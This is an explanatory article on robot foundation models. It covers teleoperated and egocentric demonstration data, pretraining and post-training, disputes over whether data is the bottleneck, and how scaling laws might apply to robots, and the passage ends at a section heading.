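# Data quality, data volume and scaling laws in robot foundation models

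## How robots learn from recorded examples

An embodied foundation model, also known as a robot foundation model, is a large neural network that learns from broad data to control robots across many tasks. Engineers usually then adapt it to particular tasks. A conventional factory robot repeats a programmed motion, whereas a foundation model computes each motion from the robot's current camera images and joint readings. It learns to do this mostly from recordings of physical tasks. The most common kind is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions. Roboticists call a trained model a *policy* when it is used to choose the robot's next actions from what the robot senses. A particular robot body, with its joints, hands and sensors, is an *embodiment*.

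### From one folded shirt to a trained model

A person can record examples of a two-armed robot folding a shirt through teleoperation, which means steering the robot itself. In a common setup, the person moves a pair of small "leader" arms, and the robot's arms copy them joint by joint. Cameras film the work while a computer logs the joint angles and commands. One complete recording, with the images and matching motions, is a *demonstration*.

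In *$\pi_0$*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) at the company Physical Intelligence trained a VLA on recordings of this kind. Their model receives two or three images, an instruction such as "fold the shirt", and the current joint angles (14 numbers for two arms with grippers). It returns a "chunk" of the next 50 actions, which covers one second of movement at the model's top rate of 50 actions a second. Each instant of the recording supplies one training example, which pairs the images, instruction and joint angles at that instant with the 50 actions the person performed next. A one-minute fold therefore yields about 3,000 examples, though neighbouring ones are nearly identical.

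The training software compares the model's prediction with the recorded actions. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains that the software then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference. $\pi_0$ uses a form of this comparison called flow matching. The software blends the recorded chunk $A$ with random noise $\epsilon$, giving $\tau A + (1-\tau)\epsilon$ for some $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and the network has to output the direction that leads from the noise to the recorded actions. The loss, or training error, is the squared distance between that output and the true direction. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and follows its own predicted directions for ten steps to produce a usable chunk. Flow matching lets the model represent several good ways to continue a fold, whose plain average might not work.

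*Behaviour cloning* trains a policy to copy the actions in demonstrations. The loss measures how closely the policy's actions match the demonstrator's, but not whether the task succeeded, for example whether a shirt ended up folded.

### Rollouts, success rates and validation loss

Researchers test whether a policy can fold shirts by running it on a robot. One complete trial is a *rollout*, and the *success rate* is the share of rollouts in which the robot completes the task. Laboratories run these tests differently. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) had a small arm pick a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. He gave each rollout 30 seconds, used ten standard ball positions and labelled each failure by type. Black and colleagues ran ten rollouts per task and gave partial credit for half-finished tasks, so their figures are average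 scores, not success rates. Ten rollouts also give only a rough estimate, since seven successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

Each rollout takes minutes of someone's attention and a reset by hand, so researchers rely on a quicker measure, the *validation loss*, which is the model's error when it predicts the actions in demonstrations kept out of training. Keeping them out matters because a large network can memorise the demonstrations it trains on. Cowling's models that trained on only 12 demonstrations reproduced those 12 almost perfectly but performed worst on the robot.

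Validation losses from different kinds of policy are not on the same scale. In a model like $\pi_0$, the loss measures how well the network repairs a deliberately corrupted chunk of actions, while in other designs it directly measures the error in the actions. A policy with low error can also fail on the robot. In a recording, each step follows from a competent person's last move, but in a rollout it follows from the policy's own, so small mistakes compound. Cowling compared five model variants at 200 demonstrations, and the one with the lowest error on held-out recordings succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts. Its arm nearly always stayed in the rest pose, a failure that demonstrations cannot contain because the demonstrator always moves.

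### Three stages of training

Most developers of these models train them on other data before the target task. Black and colleagues started with a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, already trained on images and text from the internet, and added a 300-million-parameter part to produce actions. They then trained the combined model on robot data in two stages. *Pretraining* used over 10,000 hours of recordings from seven robot configurations and 68 tasks, together with public datasets. *Post-training* used recordings of the target task, from about 5 hours for the simplest tasks to 100 or more for the hardest.

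Pretraining recordings should be varied and can be of lower quality, since clumsy attempts include mistakes and recoveries. Post-training recordings should show one consistent, fluent way of doing the job. Black and colleagues reason that a policy trained only on polished demonstrations would learn little about recovering from mistakes, because skilled demonstrators rarely make them. Post-training can also adapt a model to the robot's timing. *DeMaVLA* (2026) uses this stage to teach a folding model to plan its next chunk of actions while the robot is still carrying out the previous one.

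Some laboratories add *mid-training* between pretraining and post-training, using data aligned with the robot that will do the work. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) pretrained a VLA on 20,854 hours of first-person video of people at work. For mid-training, they recorded people and the robot doing 344 tabletop tasks in matching scenes from matching camera angles, which produced about 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data. Post-training used 100 teleoperated demonstrations per task, or 20 for rolling up a shirt. Pretraining alone beat mid-training alone on most tasks, and the combination did best. After both, a single robot demonstration was enough for up to 88% success at folding shirts, though the mid-training data already included folding.

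The robotics company Generalist pretrained its GEN-1 model on half a million hours of data from devices that people wore on the job, with no robot data, then trained it on about one hour of robot data for each task. In one demonstration, a robot running the model folded 86 T-shirts in a row without help.

The terms for the stages of training are used loosely. In an interview with Cheng for *Robotics will not get its “GPT moment” by following LLMs*, Luo Jianlan, chief scientist of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, reserves "pretraining" for training on extremely broad and even noisy data, and uses "mid-training" for aligning a model with high-quality teleoperated demonstrations. By that standard, he argues, many models sold as robot foundation models have had only mid-training or fine-tuning of someone else's open-source model.

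### Where the recordings come from

Developers of language models could collect text that people had already written. Potter notes that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, trained on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) from the internet. Text also needs no separate labels, because a model can learn by predicting how a passage ends. A home video of someone folding laundry contains no joint commands, so for robots somebody must either record the actions or reconstruct them.

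*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) arranges data sources by how easily they grow and how directly they teach a robot to move, two properties that tend to conflict. Teleoperation teaches most directly because its log holds commands the robot executed, along with their physical consequences. But each hour of recording ties up a robot, an operator and someone to reset the scene. *Physical AI* (a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) cites DROID, a shared dataset of 76,000 trajectories that took 50 collectors at 13 institutions a year to gather. Operators also often cannot feel what the robot touches, and delays and poor sightlines slow them down, so the recorded motions are less fluid than a person's own. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of what operators record ends up being useful.

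With a hand-held gripper, people can record demonstrations without a robot. In the best-known design, the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), the gripper has a camera at the wrist, and software tracks its position and opening. Three people with this device collected 1,400 demonstrations at 30 locations in 12 person-hours, according to *Physical AI*. The recordings contain no joint angles or motor behaviour, however, and a path that suits a human shoulder may be out of the robot's reach. *PDRVLA* (2026), a VLA that used about 10,259 hours of such data, addresses this by expressing all actions as gripper positions. Wearable exoskeletons and gloves come closer to recording joints. Operators using one $600 two-arm exoskeleton finished a task in 5.7 seconds on average, against 17.3 seconds by teleoperation. However, the operator has to wear the device, and someone must convert the data whenever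 the human and robot hands differ.

Egocentric data, first-person video from a camera on the head or in glasses, is even cheaper to collect. In one comparison in *Physical AI*, an hour of egocentric recording produced about 1,400 demonstrations, compared with 135 for an hour of teleoperation. But the actions have to be estimated from the video. Zheng and colleagues first reconstruct the camera's movement, then locate 21 points on each hand in every frame. From these they derive the wrist's motion relative to its starting position and fit the finger positions to the 22 joints of a robot hand. The estimates are less reliable when the hands cover each other or leave the frame, and video doesn't record force. Developers now use such data at scale anyway. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) drew on 7,831 hours of it, with hand motions already converted into action signals.

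In simulation, a physics program computes what happens, so the actions are exact and extra copies take almost no effort to make. NVIDIA's GR00T N1 team generated 780,000 trajectories in 11 hours, the equivalent of about 6,500 hours of human demonstration. However, the simulated physics can be inaccurate. A simulated drawer may slide open easily while the real one sticks, because nobody modelled its soft-close damper. Most large simulated datasets cover rigid or jointed objects, which leaves a particular gap for cloth. In one study that *Physical AI* reviews, adding simulated data to real data raised real-world performance by 38% on average. In another, on pushing objects, the gains levelled off unless the real data grew too.

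Finally, deployed robots can produce training data. A supervisor watches the policy run and takes over when it gets into trouble, recording a correction where the policy needed one. Ye and colleagues describe a clothes-folding experiment in which additional expert demonstrations helped less and less, while these interventions kept helping. Unattended rollouts take less labour to collect but are harder to use. In one public collection, 2,288 of the 3,118 rollouts are failures, and behaviour cloning on them trains the policy to repeat those failures. The policy's existing behaviour also determines which situations it encounters, so training on the data can reinforce that behaviour.

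Most developers mix these sources. *PRIME W0* (2026) uses about 10,000 hours of data, of which 60% is teleoperation for expert motions, 30% is hand-held recordings for a variety of places, and 10% is simulation for long or contact-heavy tasks that are expensive to record.

### Hours, episodes and trajectories

Developers report the size of these datasets in hours or in episodes, also called trajectories, each of which is a single recorded attempt. Hours and episode counts don't convert reliably into each other. AgiBot World Beta, a large public set of teleoperated recordings, has over seven times as many episodes as ABC-130K but fewer hours. Processing can also change the two totals by different proportions. For *CogACT2* (2026), a VLA, the developers kept 95% of AgiBot World Beta's million episodes but only 80% of its hours.

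| Data | Episodes | Hours | Average episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot World Beta, in Ye and colleagues | 1,000,000 | 2,976 | 11 seconds |
| AgiBot World Beta, in *CogACT2* | 946,507 | 2,376 | 9 seconds |
| ABC-130K, in Ye and colleagues | 130,700 | 3,591 | 99 seconds |
| Hand-held grippers, in *PDRVLA* | 1,220,000 | 10,259 | 30 seconds |
| Egocentric video, in *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* | 244,741 | 7,831 | 115 seconds |

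An hour of recording can yield very different numbers of training examples. Black and colleagues count timesteps, each of which is one training example. The public datasets in their mixture run at 2 to 10 steps a second, so an hour at the slowest rate gives 7,200 examples, while an hour at 50 steps a second gives 180,000. The faster recording has 25 times as many examples but does not show 25 times as much folding. Several cameras filming one fold can also inflate a total of video hours, so Ye and colleagues count simultaneous streams once. The number of tasks depends on how a task is defined. Black and colleagues treat clearing a table of all its dishes and rubbish as one task, whereas many earlier datasets list "pick up the cup" and "pick up the plate" as two.

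Luo complains that headline claims of millions of data points can refer to video clips, simulated runs, teleoperated trajectories or many repeats of one task, and that there is no agreed measure. The Shanghai team would instead count "effective data yield", which covers the minutes of meaningful interaction, the share of recordings that pass quality checks, and the new situations left after removing duplicates. Recordings of a robot standing still, or repeating a fold it has already done well, add hours but may teach the model nothing.

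## The argument that data, not compute or algorithms, holds robots back

A robot foundation model depends on data (the recordings it learns from), computing power and algorithms (the network design and training method). Many people who build robots think data is the weak point. Investors put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots in 2026, but the founders of Dexory, which makes a warehouse robot, say a lack of data is why robots trail so far behind chatbots (Lichtenberg, *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*, 2026).

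A *bottleneck* is the input whose improvement would now raise performance most. To find it, a laboratory would train three variants of an existing policy, each changing one input: one with twice the data, one with twice the compute (a larger model or longer training) and one with a better algorithm. It would then compare their success rates on the same rollouts. Let $P(D, C, A)$ be the success rate with data $D$, compute $C$ and algorithm $A$, and let $A'$ be the better algorithm. Data is the bottleneck when $P(2D, C, A)$ exceeds both $P(D, 2C, A)$ and $P(D, C, A')$.

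Nobody can double an algorithm, so the result depends on which improvement is chosen as $A'$. Doubling the data may also be far more expensive than doubling the compute, so the input that helps most may not be the best use of money. The answer also changes as the inputs grow. In the interview that Cheng adapted for KrASIA, Luo Jianlan of AgiBot compares the field to a barrel, which holds water only up to its shortest plank. If that plank is lengthened, another becomes the limit.

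Published results rarely separate the effect of data from the effects of compute and algorithms. Generalist reports that GEN-1 succeeds 99% of the time on a set of tasks, compared with 64% for its predecessor GEN-0 and 19% for models without pretraining. But for GEN-1 the company nearly doubled its data, used more compute and changed its algorithms, so any of the three could account for the 35-point gain over GEN-0.

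The case for data therefore rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Nobody can scrape robot data from the internet.
2. Current robot models are small and cheap to train, so compute is not what limits them.
3. Known training methods produce better robots when they get better data.
4. Much of the data that exists is too noisy or too narrow to help.

Proponents conclude that data is the bottleneck. Some make the stronger claim that good data in particular is scarce and that more hours of the usual kind would help little.

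### Robot data cannot be scraped

Roboticist Ken Goldberg estimates in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the training data of a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperated robot dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings. YouTube has some 35,000 years of video, much of it showing hands at work, but software cannot yet recover finger motions from 2D video precisely enough to train robots. Factory robots move around the clock, but their owners save little of the data, and a welding robot mostly repeats the same motions.

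Data has been easier to collect for self-driving cars than for robots, because car makers gather it from vehicles that customers have already bought, while hardly any general-purpose robots are at work. Xie Chen, whose company Guanglun Intelligence sells simulated training data, makes this comparison in Gasgoo's *The Second Half of Embodied AI* (2026).

Robot data is not free, but companies can still produce it. *GEN-0*, Generalist AI's November 2025 announcement of the model of that name, has a section headed "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". Generalist then had 270,000 hours of recordings from homes, warehouses and workplaces, and was adding over 10,000 hours a week. By April 2026 it had more than half a million hours, or about 57 years of recordings, compared with Goldberg's one. At 10,000 hours a week, though, it would still take about 1,700 years to collect 100,000 years of recordings.

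Generalist sells access to its models, and it raised $400 million at a $2 billion valuation in June 2026, as Dotson reported in *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation* (2026). It benefits if investors believe it has solved the data supply problem. Even if it has, everyone else may still be short of data, because Generalist's recordings are private. The largest open set of recordings of robots doing tasks has only 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything*. Open video of people is more plentiful, and Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a corpus of 50,000 hours with hand motions labelled.

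### Current models are small and cheap to train

Most VLAs have around 7 billion parameters, while language models passed 100 billion parameters years ago. Zhang Jianzhong told the World Robot Conference in August 2026 that many teams train a VLA on a few dozen graphics processors, or even just a few (Yicai Global, *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say*, 2026). Even very large datasets don't take long to process. GEN-0's data pipeline can feed 6.85 years of recordings into training per day, so one pass over its 270,000 hours would take about four and a half days.

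Developers have tried much bigger models. In the 2026 lecture *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained*, Jin, who teaches at the University of Alberta, traces model sizes from 35 million parameters for Google's RT-1 in 2022 to 562 billion for its PaLM-E in 2023, then down to 7 billion for OpenVLA and about 3 billion for $\pi_0$. Jin concludes from PaLM-E's generation of models that scale helped only to the extent that the data was relevant to controlling a robot.

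But general-purpose models have improved greatly since 2023. OpenAI disbanded its robotics team in November 2026 and moved the researchers to other teams as its general models started running robots, according to Shao's *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (2026). If such models can learn most of what a robot needs from sources other than robot recordings, then general compute matters more, and those recordings matter less, than Jin's history suggests.

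Low compute costs are also weak evidence that compute isn't limiting. A team may keep its model small because it has little data, and a larger model might start to help once more data arrives. Generalist reports that its 1-billion-parameter models stopped benefiting from extra data while those with 6 or 7 billion kept improving. A robot also has to react in real time, which limits the size of the model it can use. Yao Maoqing, a partner at AgiBot, says in 申 (2026), *一亿小时，通往物理AI的涌现时刻*, that models under 10 billion parameters can compute actions 10 to 20 times a second on a computer near the robot. Models several times larger would strain the processing power, memory and bandwidth of today's chips. Some developers are already building models of that size, and Koetsier (2026), *Startup Releases 50-Billion-Parameter Physical General Foundation Model For Instant Robot Intelligence*, describes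 one.

Zhang, who runs the chipmaker Moore Threads, expects the next generation of models to need clusters of thousands or tens of thousands of processors. He has a commercial interest in that prediction, which gives more weight to his view that the shortage of physical data is an even greater challenge than model size and computing needs.

Simulation lets developers use compute to produce training data. Nearly every maker of humanoid robots teaches them to walk by reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on the results of its own attempts, in a physics simulator. The company Skild gave one policy the equivalent of 1,000 years of simulated practice, after which it could control a four-legged robot whose legs engineers had sawn in half. A developer who wants more walking experience can buy more compute. Handling objects is harder to simulate, because the simulator has to model friction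 and contact accurately. The Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of simulated handling in 94,200 environments, and its policy could then put a real apple on a real plate, but the team left out cloth, liquids and tight insertions. Skild's chief executive, Deepak Pathak, expects enough variety in simulation to overcome these difficulties, but most of the experts interviewed for Understanding AI disagree. If Pathak is right, developers could largely solve the shortage of data on handling objects with more compute.

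### Known methods improve with better data

A 2017 experiment came close to isolating the effect of data. Researchers tried to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail by reinforcement learning. When they rewarded it only for driving the nail, it never learned. When they also rewarded intermediate steps, such as touching the hammer, it learned after 50 hours of training. With 25 human demonstrations, which took a few minutes to record, it needed about six hours of training and its technique was better.

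Data may also matter more than the choice of architecture. The Chinese robot company Qianxun Intelligence compared VLAs with world-action models, which predict how the scene will change as well as what the robot should do. With enough data, the two performed about equally well, according to a panel in Huxiu's *拆解具身的100万小时* (2026).

Jin gives a reason why a better algorithm can't simply replace missing data. His group steered a grasping policy around new obstacles without retraining it, by nudging each action away from collisions as the policy generated it. Weak nudges did not move the arm far enough, and strong ones pushed it into motions unlike any in its training data. The group's method widened the range of usable motions, but Jin found that steering could not create a kind of motion the policy had never learned.

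Better algorithms also raise performance and sometimes reduce the need for data, so none of this shows that data matters more than the alternatives. In some tests GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task-specific data, and Generalist credits new training and inference techniques as well as scale. Yao, who sells training data, says copying demonstrations rarely gives a stable success rate above 99%, because real workplaces always produce situations the demonstrations missed. AgiBot closes the gap with reinforcement learning on working robots. Yao says 100 robots learning in parallel can master in minutes a task that takes a single robot days.

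### Much of the existing data is too noisy or too narrow

Liu Dong, chief executive of the robotics company XYZ Embodied AI, tried to train on more than 200,000 recordings from over 20 brands of robot. The result was a "mess", he says in Gasgoo's *Embodied AI Faces More Than Just a Data Shortage* (2026). Camera angles and joint readings did not match across robots, and even two production batches of the same model can differ noticeably.

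Other complaints are that the data covers too narrow a range of conditions. Liu Lige, who leads work on warehouse robots at JD Logistics, says that laboratories mostly record parcels of standard shape, while a real warehouse is full of reflective wrapping, floppy bags and tangled tape. Peng Pai of the robot company COWA argues in the Huxiu panel that a vehicle may learn almost nothing from 100 kilometres on an empty road, while a single plastic bag at a busy market junction can expose a disagreement between its sensors.

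Yet training worked once Liu Dong's company built software that converted all his recordings to one format. In his case, the scarce input was the engineering that turns recordings into training data. Processing data can cost three to five times as much as collecting it, according to Huxiu's *具身智能的数据困境，不只在数量* (2026). Wu Wei, chief executive of Manifold AI, says that robot companies concentrate on collecting data and neglect the cleaning, labelling and quality control that are routine in autonomous driving.

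In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objects that companies are collecting the wrong kind of data, and that more or cleaner recordings of the same kind would not help. He argues that speech recognition, image labelling and language models all succeeded because engineers already knew how to capture the signal and reduce it to the parts that matter to people. Telephone engineers, for example, had long known which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has comparable technology for recording, storing and replaying touch.

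Human hands depend heavily on touch, and each fingertip has about 1,000 pressure sensors. In one experiment that Brooks describes, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds, but with her fingertips anaesthetised she fumbled and took four times as long. Companies that train robots on video, or on teleoperation without a sense of touch, collect none of this touch data. Brooks also suspects that policies learn the wrong thing, because they map what the robot senses directly to an action, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He expects profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. He discloses that his own company builds wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment.

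Generalist's results weigh somewhat against Brooks. GEN-1 learned from data recorded by devices that people wore at work, and seven months after his essay it packed phones into cases more than 100 times in a row. But Generalist calls these tasks simple, and Brooks is asking about robots that match the human hand in everything it does. Developers have started to record touch, though the Huxiu panel mentions a dataset of only 3,000 hours and blames the sensors. On Brooks's account, the bottleneck is partly hardware and partly basic research.

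### How many hours exist, and how many a robot needs

The Chinese company BrainCo, quoted in Gasgoo's *Embodied Intelligence Data, How Long Until Supply Is Sufficient?* (2026), says the world had about 500,000 hours of high-quality robot data in early 2026 and needs 10 million to train a general model. The article puts the shortfall above 99%, but these figures imply 95%. Other companies' figures are hard to reconcile with BrainCo's total.

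| Organisation | Hours reported in 2026 | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist | over 500,000 (April) | none stated |
| Maniformer | over 1 million (September) | 10 million in 2026 |
| Qianxun Intelligence | just over 100,000 (first quarter) | 1 million in 2026 |
| Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center | nearly 30,000 delivered to clients (September) | 1 million |
| Xinghaitu | none stated | 1 million in 2026, 10 million in three years |
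| JD.com | none stated | 5 million of human video in a year, over 10 million in two |

Maniformer, AgiBot's data subsidiary, claims a million hours of data, twice BrainCo's estimate for the whole world. Part of the difference is timing, since companies collected a great deal between January and September, but most of it probably comes from what the two companies count. Maniformer made its recordings without robots, using devices that people wear or hold, while BrainCo doesn't define high-quality data. Each company also grades its own recordings. Robot makers who buy data complain that its quality varies between suppliers, according to interviews for Yicai Global's *China’s Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026).

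Estimates of how much data robots need differ even more. Gao Jiyang, who runs the robot maker Xinghaitu, expects a breakthrough between 1 million and 10 million hours. Yao says robots need 100 million hours to reach a 70% to 80% success rate on common tasks, though he also expects a leap comparable to GPT-3.5 around the end of 2027 if the industry accumulates on the order of 10 million hours of data. Caixin's *具身智能训练面临数据瓶颈 行业探索多样化采集* (2026) reported in November that Tan Ping, a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, puts the requirement for practical use at up to 1 billion hours. Goldberg's 100,000 years comes to about 880 million hours.

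These numbers are mostly converted from language models, and the conversion rate is close to arbitrary. Yao equates 100 trillion tokens, the training text of a leading language model, with 10 billion hours of speech, or 10,000 tokens an hour. But a robot model takes in images. If it sees three cameras at ten frames a second and turns each image into 256 tokens, a common setting, an hour of recording holds about 28 million tokens, and 100 trillion tokens take only 3.6 million hours. Most of those tokens repeat the previous frame, so neither rate measures how much the model learns. The target token count is also a choice, and *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* starts from 2 trillion instead. Peng points out that nobody can confirm or refute such thresholds until someone reaches them.

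The sellers among these speakers tend to gain from their own estimates. Yao, who chairs Maniformer, puts the requirement at 100 million hours and says no single company could meet it. Gao's company has helped launch a joint venture to accumulate data. Financial interest doesn't fully explain the estimates, though, since the highest comes from Tan, an academic.

Gordon Cheng, a roboticist at the Technical University of Munich, doubts that robots need so much data. His team has robots watch people slice bread, sort oranges or play with exercise balls, and tries to teach them the purpose of each action so that they don't have to copy every movement. He says that this takes little data even at larger scale, but a handful of tasks can't show how the need for data grows when a robot has to do thousands. Still, Gao estimates that a person spends only about 100,000 waking hours interacting with the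 physical world before turning 18, a tenth of his lowest threshold. People are born with much that a neural network has to learn, so the comparison proves little, but it suggests that a better learning method could reduce the data robots need.

### Whether quality is scarcer than volume

Many Chinese robotics executives now make the strong form of this argument, that the industry has plenty of recordings but too few good ones. Generalist, which has more data than almost anyone, also found that quality and diversity mattered more than volume. Volume has grown fast. If every company in the table with a one-year target met it, together they would add 17 million hours, more than Gao's highest threshold.

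Quality and volume are partly interchangeable, however. If a share $q$ of $H$ recorded hours is usable, there are $qH$ usable hours, and doubling either factor has the same effect. Improving $q$ is usually the better investment at first, because wasted hours still cost money to record and process. But $q$ cannot exceed 1, so a company that can use a quarter of its recordings gains at most a factor of four from cleaning them up. That would not close the gap to 100 million hours if Yao's estimate is right. After that, the company has to record more hours or more informative ones, as in Liu Lige's tangled tape example.

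The strong version of the argument therefore holds only if the very large estimates of how much data robots need are wrong, or if an hour of well-chosen data is worth many ordinary hours. Tan, who gives the largest estimate, says that volume without quality will not produce a reliable model, and that nobody yet knows how to balance the two.

### Deployment as the missing piece

Luo agrees that good interaction data is far too scarce, especially recordings that include failures and corrections. But he thinks the real problem is that nobody has connected deployment, data and retraining in a loop, which collecting more data in advance doesn't address. In his plan, a fleet of robots works in real shops and warehouses and sends back records of what happened. A central system retrains the model and sends the improved version to the robots, which become useful enough to deploy in more places. He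 thinks current hardware is good enough for this.

Luo judges such a loop by how much effort each new site requires. The first 20 convenience stores might need a lot of data, but the hundredth should need almost none. He says nobody can yet calculate how much data it takes to reach that point. Out of 100 million households, the field may need recordings from 80 million, or 10,000 may be enough. AgiBot sells robots, so this view also favours its business.

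Deployment raises a "chicken-and-egg problem", in Pathak's words, because a robot has to be useful before anyone will let it work and collect data. Xi Yue, co-founder of the robot maker Robotera, would bring robots to 70 points out of 100 before sending them to customers, then improve them to 90 or more through real work. Goldberg would make robots useful enough to deploy by combining learned models with conventional engineering, such as explicit motion planning. His company, Ambi Robotics, sorts parcels this way. Its machines drop a package a few times an hour and a person steps in, but over four years they have handled more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data.

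Those 22 years of data all come from handling parcels, however. A deployed robot collects data mainly on tasks it already performs, and Goldberg proposes expanding step by step into related skills, as Ambi did when it went from sorting packages to stacking them. That could be slow. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* points out that robots face many distinct problems that each come up often, and that a policy may need a lot of data to fix any one of them.

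There is little evidence so far that the loop speeds up. Yao says that AgiBot's first factory deployments took three or four months and that some repeat projects now take one or two weeks, but he credits better tools and a standard operating platform as well as data. Xi forecasts a similar drop from months to weeks in logistics. Neither says how much new data each additional site needs, which Luo's test requires.

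## What a scaling law for robots would have to show

Developers of language models use scaling laws to estimate how well a model will perform before they train it, and many people who collect robot data hope to find a similar law for robots. A formula linking hours of data to performance would let the industry calculate how much data it needs. Current guesses range from 1 million to 1 billion hours.

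### Scaling laws in language models

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that predicts performance from the amount of data, the model size or the compute. To find one, researchers train a series of models that differ in one of these inputs, measure each model's loss on held-out data and fit a curve through the results. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI did this for language models in 2020. Their loss, which measured how badly a model predicted the next fragment of unseen text, fell along a smooth curve, a power law, as data, model size or compute grew. Some of these trends spanned a range of more than ten million to one, according to *Physical AI*.

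Because the curves were so regular, developers could train a few small language models, fit a curve and forecast the loss of a much larger one. They could also work out how to divide a budget between a bigger model and more text. However, Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, note that a larger language model's abilities are often hard to predict, even when its loss is predictable.

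### The formulas

For data alone, the power law is

$$L = \left(\frac{c}{D}\right)^a$$

where $L$ is the loss, $D$ is the amount of data, and $c$ and $a$ are constants that researchers fit to their results. The constant $c$ is the amount of data at which the formula gives a loss of 1. The exponent $a$ sets how fast the loss falls, since doubling the data multiplies the loss by $2^{-a}$. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line with slope $-a$.

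Multiplying the data by $k$ multiplies the loss by $k^{-a}$, so halving the loss takes $2^{1/a}$ times as much data. That is about 10 times as much if $a$ is 0.3, and 1,024 times as much if $a$ is 0.1. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.076 for text, which implies about 9,000 times as much. To halve its loss, a robot company with 500,000 hours of recordings would need about 5 million hours at an exponent of 0.3, and 512 million at an exponent of 0.1. Much of the disagreement over how many hours robots need could therefore be disagreement about the value of $a$.

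Some error usually remains however much data a model sees. Two good demonstrators may fold the same shirt differently, for example, and no model can predict which way the next one will choose. Researchers often add a floor, $E$, to allow for this:

$$L = E + \left(\frac{c}{D}\right)^a$$

More data shrinks only the part of the loss above the floor. If the loss is 1.0, the floor is 0.2 and $a$ is 0.3, halving the loss means cutting the reducible part from 0.8 to 0.3. That takes about 26 times the data, compared with about 10 times if the floor were zero. If the floor is 0.5 or more, no amount of data can halve the loss.

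In a log-linear relation, $L = p - q \log_2 D$, each doubling of the data removes the same absolute amount of error, $q$. The table compares the three formulas, each of which gives an error of 0.50 at 1,000 hours of data and 0.45 at 2,000 hours.

| Hours of data | Log-linear | Power law | Power law with a floor of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
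| 4,000 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 8,000 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 1,024,000 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 2,048,000 | −0.05 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

A log-linear law must eventually fail, because it predicts negative error beyond some finite amount of data. A log-linear law for the success rate eventually predicts more than 100%. Such a law can still fit well over a short range, since it approximates a power law with a small exponent. Near $D_0$, the power law $L_0(D/D_0)^{-a}$ is close to $L_0(1 - a \ln(D/D_0))$, which is linear in $\ln D$.

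To be as useful as those for language models, a scaling law for robots would have to use a metric that tracks success on a real robot, cover a wide range of data, and predict results left out of the fit. It would also need a unit of data that keeps its meaning as the dataset grows, and it would have to account for data, model size and compute together. Finally, other laboratories with other robots would have to find the same law.

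### Wide range and real predictions

Up to 8,000 hours, the three formulas' predicted errors in the table differ by at most 0.02, which is far too little for tests of ten rollouts to detect. At a million hours, one formula predicts zero error and another predicts 0.25.

Many robot studies cover a narrow range of data volumes. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that success rates kept rising as pretraining data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, less than a sevenfold increase. If failures followed a power law with an exponent of 0.1, this increase would remove only 17% of them. If the policy failed half the time before the increase, a laboratory would need about 250 rollouts of each version just for the difference to match the usual 95% margin of error.

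A good fit is weak evidence for any particular formula. Researchers often report the correlation between the logarithm of the data and the logarithm of the error, where a value near −1 means the points lie close to a straight line. The table's log-linear figures for 1,000 to 8,000 hours have a correlation of −0.999, even though they don't follow a power law. Sartor and Thompson fit curves to studies with as few as three data points, the minimum for a power law with a floor. That formula has three constants, so it can pass exactly through almost any three points whose decline slows down.

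Predicting a result left out of the fit is much harder than matching the results used in it. *Physical AI* recommends predicting a larger run from small ones, then checking the forecast against the actual result. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *RoboJEPA* with world models, which predict how a scene will change in response to a robot's actions. They fitted four formulas to results from models with up to 2 billion parameters, then compared the forecasts with results from models of 4 and 8 billion. On recordings from a real robot, a power law with a floor was off by 0.002, while a variant whose exponent changes as compute grows was off by 0.0006.

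The choice of formula also changed how much room for improvement the results implied. On simulated kitchens, the estimated floor was 0.075 with the plain power law and 0.171 with the variant, so the power law leaves much more room. Zholus and colleagues chose the variant because it best predicted the results of the two largest models, so they would need a still larger model to test that choice.

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) extrapolated further in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. From experiments with at most 32 environment-object pairs, they calculated that a robot would need 1,191 pairs to score 0.99 out of 1 at placing a computer mouse on its pad. They left this forecast for others to check. They also left out the error floor because they had only six data points, too few to justify a third constant. If the true floor is above 0.01, the robot will never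 score 0.99, however many pairs it trains on.

### A unit of data that keeps its meaning

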